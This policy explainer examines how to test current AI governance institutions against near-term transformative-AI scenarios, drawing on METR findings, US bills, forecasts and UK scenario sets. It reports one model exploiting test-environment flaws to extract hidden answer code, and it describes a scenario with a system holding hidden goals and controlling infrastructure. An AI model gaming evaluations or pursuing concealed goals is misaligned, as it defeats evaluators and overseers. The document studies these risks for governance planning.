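# Using near-term transformative AI scenarios to test governance institutions and their possible successors

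## What it means to test institutions against a near-term AI scenario

To test governance institutions against a near-term AI scenario, policy analysts assume that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while today's governments, laws and regulators are still largely in place. They then work out whether those institutions could cope and how they might need to be repaired or replaced. For example, they might ask which public body would know if an AI developer automated its own research next year, who could decide how to respond, and what those decision-makers could order.

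Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody can observe a change of that size in advance, so analysts usually use a marker, either the automation of most cognitive work or of AI research itself. The AI research marker is harder for governments to work with, because the change would begin inside a company before any product reached a customer.

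### The question as it stood at the end of 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the automation of AI research from inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with rare access to unreleased results, computing data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI.

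METR, however, is not a public body, and it came by invitation. Anthropic also had the right to redact, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that the public has learned about the technology and its risks primarily from the companies, which the Trump administration encourages to police themselves. Anthropic did make one formal disclosure, in a filing for its planned share offering. The company wrote there, in a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Such filings go to the securities regulator, whose job is to protect investors.

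Other regulators do receive private periodic reports from developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that require them, but still judges outside oversight of internally used models to be limited. SB 53 is unusually direct in requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. The European code lists the capability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk, so whether the EU's AI Act covers models that never leave the company is a pressing question.

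It is harder to say who could decide. In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States keeps its lead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, religious organisations and others. The Justice Department has its own task force, and Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its remit as misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and people engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A company that lawfully automates its own research does not obviously fall within that remit.

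The government's power to give developers orders is even weaker. Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Leading developers also signed an accord with Trump in September, which he called morally binding. They have since promised internal monitoring teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

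A bill before the House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. It would therefore not cover a model that its developer kept for its own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes such gaps to habits inherited from product regulation, in which development comes first, deployment follows, and legal duties begin when something enters the market.

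### From an assumption to a repair

To test an institution, an analyst first makes an assumption, for example that a developer automates most of its AI research in 2027 while governments stay as they are. This isn't enough for a test because it leaves out what happens next, so the analyst builds a scenario, which is a coherent account of one way events could unfold from that assumption. The scenario serves as a test condition, and the analyst doesn't claim that it is likely.

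GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, outlines a near-term AI scenario. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more. In this scenario, those systems help build better successors, the effective workforce grows again, and years of progress happen in months or less. A modest lead over competitors could then become decisive, while humans might have little or no oversight of the research.

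The analyst uses the events to identify functions, which are the things somebody must do for the events to go tolerably. GovAI's recommendations are easy to restate as functions. Somebody must be able to see how far the automation has gone, for instance through auditors stationed inside the companies, and to hold the process back by setting safety requirements for further development or stopping a high-stakes experiment. Governments also need emergency plans for a major cyber attack, a disrupted labour market or a loss of control over the AI systems.

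Putting functions before bodies matters. An analyst who started from the existing agencies and asked how to strengthen them might well arrive at something like the American AI Security Act, a House bill under which the National Security Agency would review powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk, the reviews would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The list leaves out the automation of research, so the agency could review models competently but for the wrong capabilities.

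An institutional gap is a function that the scenario requires and that no existing institution has the knowledge, authority, means or time to perform. Before claiming a gap, an analyst has to check whether existing powers could be extended to cover the case. Even if no agency's remit includes AI research, for example, a president might stretch an older emergency power to cover it.

The test also depends on what counts as a governance institution, which here means a standing body or set of rules, public or international, that can make, apply or enforce binding decisions. METR does not qualify, because it can inspect a company when invited but cannot bind it. Nor does the accord's oversight committee, which would judge whether companies keep a voluntary promise. It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Force qualifies. Its announced work is coordination, and a test would have to establish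 whether it can compel anyone to act.

Where a gap is real, the analyst looks for a way to fill it. Sometimes repairing an existing institution is enough. For example, a version of the Kill Switch Act that covered internal use would give Homeland Security an authority it lacks. In other cases the proposal is a successor institution, a new or rebuilt institution meant to perform a function that an existing one cannot perform in the scenario. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. It is a borderline candidate, because such a committee can investigate and recommend, but only Congress as a whole can legislate. Even a proposal this modest meets resistance from existing institutions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report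 that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

### Policies and the bodies that carry them out

Scenario work on AI has often tested policies, but a policy can pass a test that the institution behind it would fail. Testing a policy means asking whether a rule would produce the intended result in a given future. Hua and Belfield did this for European competition law, in a study reviewed by Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios. They asked how effectively the law could be enforced under different assumptions about the speed of AI development, the capability of the systems, the inputs that mattered most to progress, and the number of leading developers and the relations between them.

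Testing an institution means asking what a particular body could actually do in that future with the staff, information and legal powers it has, including about matters that no rule foresaw. The Kill Switch Act shows how much this can differ from testing a policy. Suppose Congress closed the hole for internal use. As a policy, the act might then look adequate, since companies would have to report an incident within 15 days and the department could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. But if a year's worth of progress arrived in a month, a pace of the kind GovAI describes, the 15 days would span about half a year of progress at the old rate, and the 90 days that the bill allows for writing the rules would span three years. At the doubled rate that METR estimated for Anthropic, the 15 days would span only a month of progress, which an ordinary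 agency could perhaps handle. The act's text is the same in both cases, but the pace affects whether the department could learn of an incident, understand it and decide while its order would still matter.

### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

A forecast states how probable an event is or when it will probably happen, and the forecaster can later be scored against what happened. A scenario only has to be coherent and possible, and its value lies in what it reveals about the institutions being tested. Bank supervisors use scenarios this way when they test a lender's books against a recession that may never come. Similarly, if no public body could detect an automated laboratory, that is a fact about public bodies today, however likely or unlikely such a laboratory is.

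A practical reason not to wait for forecasters before testing institutions is that AI is a field of deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. Convergence Analysis collects some of the evidence for this. In a large survey, AI experts' answers varied widely and shifted with the phrasing of the question, and the researchers who ran it warned against treating even the aggregate as an accurate guide. In a tournament on existential risks, experts and practised forecasters debated for months, with incentives to persuade each other, but their estimates on AI still failed to converge.

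People also disagree about things that have already happened. According to Hyperdimensional, after METR published, some sceptics complained of a lack of empirical rigour, while others attributed Anthropic's gains to its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the acceleration. Informed people disagree about what caused a recent and fairly well-documented case, so there is no probability for next year's events that all of them would accept.

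Deciding whether to adopt a reform requires some estimate of probabilities. If the reform helps in one scenario and does harm in another, policymakers have to judge which is more likely. Convergence Analysis accordingly treats scenario planning as a complement to forecasting that helps identify the questions worth forecasting. People may also come to expect a scenario because it is vivid. The Hyperdimensional essay, whose author works at OpenAI, raises a similar worry that fear of runaway self-improvement will produce laws that treat any use of AI to improve AI as pathological. The worry is fair. A failed test shows that an institution would fail under stated conditions, but justifying a reform also requires showing that those conditions are likely or grave enough to warrant it.

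Planners faced this problem long before AI. In the 1950s Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wrote out sequences of events by which a nuclear war might start and spread, because there was no series of past nuclear wars from which to calculate the odds. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack's planning group at the oil company Shell gave managers scenarios that included a steep rise in the price of oil, shortly before the 1973 crisis caused one. Wack cared less about predicting the rise than about changing how the managers thought. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, described a computational method for planning under deep uncertainty. They tested candidate policies in large numbers of simulated futures to find the conditions in which each one failed, rather than searching for the policy that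 did best in a single expected future. Tests of institutions are also used to find the conditions that cause failure, but they tend to rely on a handful of written scenarios rather than a computer model.

### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to decide where an AI scenario should begin, which he called AI strategy nearcasting. He believed that advanced AI might make this the most important century in human history, but he could name few actions that would clearly help, because a step that is useful on one theory of how events will go can be harmful on another. For example, someone who fears careless development will want everyone to slow down, while someone who fears that the wrong people will develop advanced AI first may want a trusted developer to hurry. Choosing between them requires knowing how serious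 each danger is, which is very hard to judge for a technology that may be decades away and may use methods nobody has invented.

Nearcasting means answering such strategic questions while assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky took the name from nowcasting, which estimates who would win an election if people voted today and is easier than predicting the result on the real date. His first case was an imaginary company that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. The company uses recognisable training methods, in which people reward a model for good behaviour on many kinds of task, and it can hold a system back for roughly 6 to 24 months for safety.

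Karnofsky gave several reasons for nearcasting, all of which he called speculative. Assuming a world like today's lets an analyst ask concrete questions, such as what a particular company should do with a particular system, and then ask how the answers would change if the world were different. The analyst can also use present evidence, such as how developers train models now. Preparation is most useful if transformative AI comes soon, because there will be little time to think, and in that case the world will probably still resemble the present one, as nearcasting assumes. Karnofsky also hoped that people could learn, if crudely, by repeating the exercise every few years and seeing which conclusions survive.

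He acknowledged that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards. His own scenario implied that transformative AI would arrive sooner than he thought likely, and the world may change a good deal before it arrives.

Karnofsky assumed a near date for transformative AI to work out what an AI company should do. The same assumption also lets analysts study institutions as they are now, which he did not need to do. An analyst who sets transformative AI in 2050 has to invent the governments of 2050 too, and if one of them fails, the reason may be how the analyst imagined it. With a near date, the analyst can read the actual statute and count the days in the actual deadline. The analyst can also check whether the agency employs anyone who could interpret what a developer sends it, and other people can verify the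 findings.

A test of today's institutions needs a specific date. As of early December 2026, the accord's committee had not met, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers was due in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported bipartisan interest in several areas but also uncertainty about the scope and timing of any law because of divided government. An analyst who counted these pending measures as existing institutions would find far fewer gaps than one who counted only the law in force. A usable test therefore treats whatever is still a promise or a bill on its chosen date as a possible repair.

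## What makes a near-term scenario credible enough to plan for

An analyst can learn something about an institution from any coherent, possible scenario, but preparing for one takes money, staff and legislative time that a government could use elsewhere. Before an agency prepares for a developer that automates its own research in 2027, somebody has to show that the scenario deserves the effort.

### Possible, plausible and probable

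People who argue about whether an AI scenario is "realistic" often apply different standards without noticing. A scenario is possible if it is consistent with itself and with established facts. This excludes very little. For instance, it is possible that a student working alone will build transformative AI on a laptop next spring. A scenario is plausible if an analyst can trace a causal path to it from present evidence and say what would bring about each step. To call a scenario probable, someone has to estimate its likelihood and find that it is high.

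The automation of most AI research at one developer in 2027 is plausible in this sense. The scenario starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, largely because of AI. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. According to Infobae, METR also found no evidence of a major constraint in algorithms, computing or data that would halt progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about such constraints several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Unlike the story of the student and the laptop, this scenario has steps that a critic can dispute with evidence.

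A plausible scenario may still be improbable, since each step could go another way. Planners must therefore decide whether plausibility is enough or whether they also need to estimate the scenario's probability.

### RAND's advice and the evidence behind it

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examine how people try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They use AGI to mean, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They advise officials to spend less effort on precise probabilities and to plan for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Defence planners already plan for a war over Taiwan this way, without waiting for agreement on how likely it is.

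The least obvious of these conditions is that a scenario be demanding. A scenario that existing arrangements would handle comfortably requires no new preparation, so Sarma and colleagues favour those for which preparation is inadequate. They also argue that plans made for an inconvenient future are often useful in milder ones, and they warn against planning only for comfortable futures that seem probable. However, their advice doesn't settle how plausible a scenario must be, and any sufficiently alarming one will count as consequential.

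Sarma and colleagues put less weight on probabilities because nobody can yet check the forecasts. AGI has not arrived, so no forecaster has a record of dating it correctly. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Most of the influential models were each built by a single team or person, and outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Some of these models also depend on estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, which vary by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any particular date as a weak one.

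The RAND report discloses that language models drafted most of it. The lead researcher supplied outlines, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the drafts, and the human authors checked and revised them. They caught errors that included citations of nonexistent papers and claims stated more confidently than the original source allowed. Each co-author then went through every reference. Even so, the summary defines "high-level machine intelligence", the target of a well-known expert survey, as machines outperforming humans at every task, while a later chapter defines it as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person. The companies that make these models have an interest in how soon people expect AGI. The human authors noticed no consistent slant in the errors, though they allowed that different models might share blind spots. Readers can judge the planning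 advice on its reasoning, but they would do well to check the report's summaries of other people's research against the originals.

### How soon, and how soon for what

METR's time horizon is the measure people cite most often when arguing that transformative AI is near. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's newest update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and gives the doubling time in the earlier chart as four months. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

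The update added much longer tasks, which METR badly needed. In May it had warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it had already estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Cheating also makes measurement harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

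METR's staff also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. They found none of the AI evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for any scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm.

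Evidence from daily work inside AI companies is less dramatic than the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He found that models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times faster. But OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

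Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and one of its earlier trials supports that caution. Experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 took 19 per cent longer over their work but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

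Naam's short tasks are compatible with METR's estimate of a doubled pace. A researcher who hands over dozens of small jobs and checks the results can work much faster even if no model could run the project alone. Planners therefore have good present evidence for a scenario in which AI greatly speeds up human researchers, but a scenario in which AI replaces them entirely requires further steps that nobody has yet observed.

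Similar differences in measurement affect assessments of *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI research that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In February 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that progress on the quantitative ones had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's Anthropic study that progress is several months ahead of the scenario, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. Naam measures what a model finishes unaided, while Zvi considers how quickly a whole company advances. Zvi's extrapolation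 also assumes that AI will develop, on schedule, the judgement METR found lacking.

Forecasts of AGI vary even more, partly because they date different events.

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, under the question's own criteria | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, under stricter criteria | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
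| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | As above | 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, late 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. The panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI, in its demanding sense, would arrive before 2100. In their 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about two events that sound almost alike, but the answers were 69 years apart.

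The table does not cover the automation of AI research inside a company. A system could run a developer's experiments without surpassing lawyers or architects, so an official who set aside a 2027 scenario because the expert panel forecasts 2050 would be relying on a forecast of a different event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably within the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. On their account, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

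Clearer definitions would not remove all the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues find that even people in the same organisation with the same data disagree. Most forecasts have nonetheless moved to earlier dates. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, and the researchers' date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later in late 2025, from about 2027 to about 2030.

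### Two illustrative calculations

A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true as written, even if each step looks reasonable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole scenario comes true is about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it is still only about 35 per cent.

Readers tend to find a detailed scenario more likely because detail makes it easier to imagine. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States. Another group estimated the probability of the break alone. The first group gave the higher probability, even though the break alone must be at least as likely, since it includes every case in which an invasion comes first.

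An outcome can be far more likely than any one story that leads to it. If five mutually exclusive storylines each have about an 11 per cent chance, and all end with a developer automating its research without any regulator knowing, the chance of that ending is about 54 per cent. The analyst can also remove steps that don't affect the test. For example, whether a regulator could detect automated research may depend on only three of a story's ten steps. If each of those has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 51 per cent. The name of the developer and the month of the breakthrough help readers follow the story, but a preparation that works only if those details are right is a poor use of resources.

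The other calculation asks when preparation pays. Let *p* be the probability of the scenario, *L* the loss if nobody prepares, *r* the share of that loss that the preparation would avert, and *C* its cost. Preparation pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

A preparation that costs 2 units and averts 10 per cent of a 1,000-unit loss saves 100 units if the scenario happens, so it breaks even when the scenario's probability, *p*, is 2 per cent. Somebody who thinks the scenario quite unlikely might still pay for the preparation.

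Many disagreements about dates matter less by this standard, because people whose central estimates lie decades apart can still agree that the probability over the next few years exceeds 2 per cent. The researchers in the 2023 survey, for example, gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, but they also gave a 10 per cent chance that it would happen by 2027.

The break-even probability depends on *r*, which is often the least certain input. If the preparation averts 1 per cent of the loss instead of 10, the break-even probability rises to 20 per cent. For a successor institution that nobody has tried, an analyst may have no good way to choose between 1 and 10 per cent. *r* could even be negative, in which case no probability would justify the expense. For example, an agency with the power to shut down data centres might use it against the wrong company,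 or a future government might abuse it.

The cost of preparing is also harder to estimate than it looks. Sarma and colleagues list harms from preparing too much that don't appear in any budget, such as compliance burdens that favour large companies over start-ups, restrictions that hamper defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody carries out. The rule also compares preparing only with doing nothing, although the same money might achieve more if spent on another danger, or in two years, when more is known.

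Its most serious weakness is that tiny probabilities of huge losses can dominate the result. If *L* rises to a billion units and *p* falls to one in a million, the same preparation appears to be worth 100 units, or 50 times its cost. Anyone can produce such a result by imagining a larger catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues object similarly to the common argument that under-preparing is worse than over-preparing, which they think can justify almost any precaution if taken far enough.

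Requiring a plausible causal path before anyone does the multiplication removes many of these cases, because nobody can estimate what share of a catastrophe a preparation would avert without knowing how it could happen. The requirement does not settle cases in which the path is clear but very unlikely, and for those it helps to look for measures that are useful in several scenarios. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, which should be worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. For such a measure, *p* covers every scenario in which it would help, so the case for it depends less on any one scenario.

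### Risks that fall outside the register

Governments already have procedures for deciding which dangers deserve a plan, and these can be much stricter than the rule above. The UK bases its public register of national risks on its National Security Risk Assessment. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years.

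The likelihood floor would rarely exclude a serious AI scenario. A 2 per cent chance spread evenly over five years is about 0.4 per cent a year, which is 400 times the floor. The floor would also exclude scenarios with vanishingly small probabilities, which the expected-loss rule admits. But someone must estimate a scenario's likelihood before the floor can be applied, and there is no agreed estimate for AI.

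The two-year horizon matters more because, under the rule that Mengesha and colleagues describe, assessors working in late 2026 would leave out an emerging risk expected in 2029 even if they thought it as likely as not. Once the risk was only two years away, there might be too little time to pass a law and recruit people to enforce it. A short horizon does less harm with floods or heatwaves because the bodies responsible for handling them already exist.

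Putting a risk on the register does not guarantee useful preparation either. An influenza pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but planners prepared too narrowly. They did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, which weakened the response to COVID-19. The British government has since added a National Capabilities Assessment, which checks what the state could do in a crisis as well as which crises are likely. But Mengesha and colleagues find that the register still treats AI as a chronic influence on other risks rather than as a possible emergency itself.

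### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of near-term planning in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that society changes at the speed at which AI spreads through the economy, rather than the speed at which AI methods are invented. The spread takes time because organisations have to redesign their work, employees have to learn new tasks, and regulators and insurers have to be satisfied, especially where mistakes can be fatal. The standard comparison is electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories began adopting it.

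If AI follows this pattern, institutions will have years to watch its effects and adjust. Building them around a sudden transformation would then be wasteful, and it could be harmful if fear of the scenario led governments to concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock, whether or not AI causes them. Stronger computer security, for instance, helps against human criminals today and would help against AI systems later. The history in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lends this argument some support, since societies did eventually bring printing, industrial machinery and even nuclear weapons under new norms and institutions.

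Slow diffusion is a strong argument against scenarios in which a new model transforms hospitals, courts and factories within months. It is a weaker argument against the automation of AI research, where the developer is also the user. Anthropic can give its researchers a better model without a hospital's approval or any change in how its customers work. Sarma and colleagues point out that if progress inside laboratories were rapid but its economic effects were slow, outsiders would see little of what was happening. Slow diffusion could therefore make this scenario more dangerous by removing the warning that a changing economy would otherwise provide.

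Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research has bottlenecks of its own. METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations from AI models fits their view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America, that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. That is a good reason to doubt that progress will suddenly multiply, but it does not account for the acceleration METR has already estimated. Makrehchi notes that printing also took decades to spread and to govern, and that people had to create many of the institutions that eventually coped with it. He proposes watching whether labour markets, education and law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months. If they were overwhelmed, a government that had waited to find out would learn it too late to act.

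General resilience and scenario planning conflict less than they seem to. A government that wants to be resilient still has to decide which functions to strengthen, and testing them against demanding scenarios is one way to find out which would fail.

### If something else changes first

Near-term tests assume that transformative AI will arrive while institutions are still much like today's. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) that whether this holds depends on which transformation comes first, and sketches three paths.

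In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, so the main decision-making institutions have hardly changed when AGI arrives. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up business and research across the board. Many people lose their jobs, AI becomes a much bigger political issue, and quite different groups may hold power by the time anyone can build AGI. On a third path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Governments might then understand their situation far better than they can today, or AI systems might mislead them on a scale that is impossible now.

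Testing today's institutions suits the silent path well but the other paths badly. On those others, an analyst might recommend a new coordinating body for a job that AI-assisted negotiation will have made easy, or rely on a legislature that has lost the public's trust. For people who expect the third path, Forethought advises giving less priority to plans that depend on current ways of making collective decisions. It also doubts the silent path is likely, since today's AI systems already seem close to causing important changes and technologies rarely advance in one great leap. It suspects the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world AI has already transformed.

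Events in 2026 give some support for letting institutions change within a scenario. An analyst who had settled on a fixed set of institutions in January would have left out both the Super Intelligence Force and the accord with developers.

The objection is weaker for scenarios set sooner. In a test set 12 months ahead, most statutes, courts and agencies will be the ones that exist now, even if AI changes a good deal around them. Forethought itself does not think that working on the silent path is clearly wrong. It also argues that people can predict early transformations better than late ones, and that only people alive before a transformation can prepare for it. Both are reasons to take near-term scenarios seriously.

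A scenario set at a later date has to specify the order of events leading up to it. An analyst who sets the automation of AI research in 2031 needs to say how AI has by then changed employment, elections and the way officials get their information. Each of these changes might not happen, so adding them makes the scenario less likely. A close date largely avoids this problem, but it leaves out scenarios in which AI has already changed the government that must respond.

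## How a set of scenarios is built and chosen

Even a credible scenario tests an institution under only one set of conditions. A regulator that copes when three rival companies gradually automate their research might fail if one of them moves much faster than the others, or if anyone can download the models. Analysts therefore use sets of scenarios, and the weaknesses they can find depend on how they build the set.

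### Crossing the uncertainties

One way to build a set of scenarios is morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised in the 1940s. The analyst lists the main things that could turn out differently, gives each a few possible outcomes and considers every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, so most of the work is discarding them, usually by checking each pair of outcomes and removing combinations that contain two that could not occur together.

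The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers and officials, used a version of this technique in 2023. Its team grouped 27 uncertainties under five headings: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate (GO-Science, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, 2024). For each heading, the team described two plausible extremes for 2030. On capability, one extreme was gradual improvement in systems that answer requests under human supervision, and the other was an early form of AGI that could improve itself and set its own goals.

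Five headings with two extremes each give 32 combinations. The team compared every pair of outcomes and removed the combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the team chose the five scenarios that seemed most diverse and interesting.

More than 70 experts contributed to the project, but they worked quickly because the government wanted the results for its AI Safety Summit that November. The method also has weaknesses that more time would not have removed. The pairwise check catches contradictions, but it can also discard combinations that merely surprise the people doing the checking. The method also varies only the factors that the analyst has classed as uncertain, so a factor wrongly treated as settled would stay the same in every scenario, and no test would reveal the mistake. For example, GO-Science treated it as fairly settled in all five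 scenarios that a few companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would stay at or near the frontier, which has largely held.

### The British scenarios of 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, replaces the five headings with six and scores each from 1 to 5. The extra heading, labour displacement, separates AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. Six scales with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, too many to discuss one by one. Four of the five new scenarios each adapt a scenario from 2023, so the earlier vote still influences the set.

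| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The ends of each scale mark the limits of what GO-Science considers plausible in 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and the public can use the best models.

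In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as computing power and good data run short, and organisations give AI limited freedom to act. AI speeds up AI research but doesn't fully automate it. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but freely downloadable models nearly match the best commercial ones and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still supervise most tasks and allied countries share safety standards. AI is just as capable in Transformation Economy as in Augmented Growth, but two American companies dominate the market and many firms replace their staff.

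Take-Off most closely resembles the scenario of automated AI research discussed so far. AI self-improvement accelerates, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which is racing China. The most advanced system has acquired goals that its developers don't know about, and it already controls critical infrastructure.

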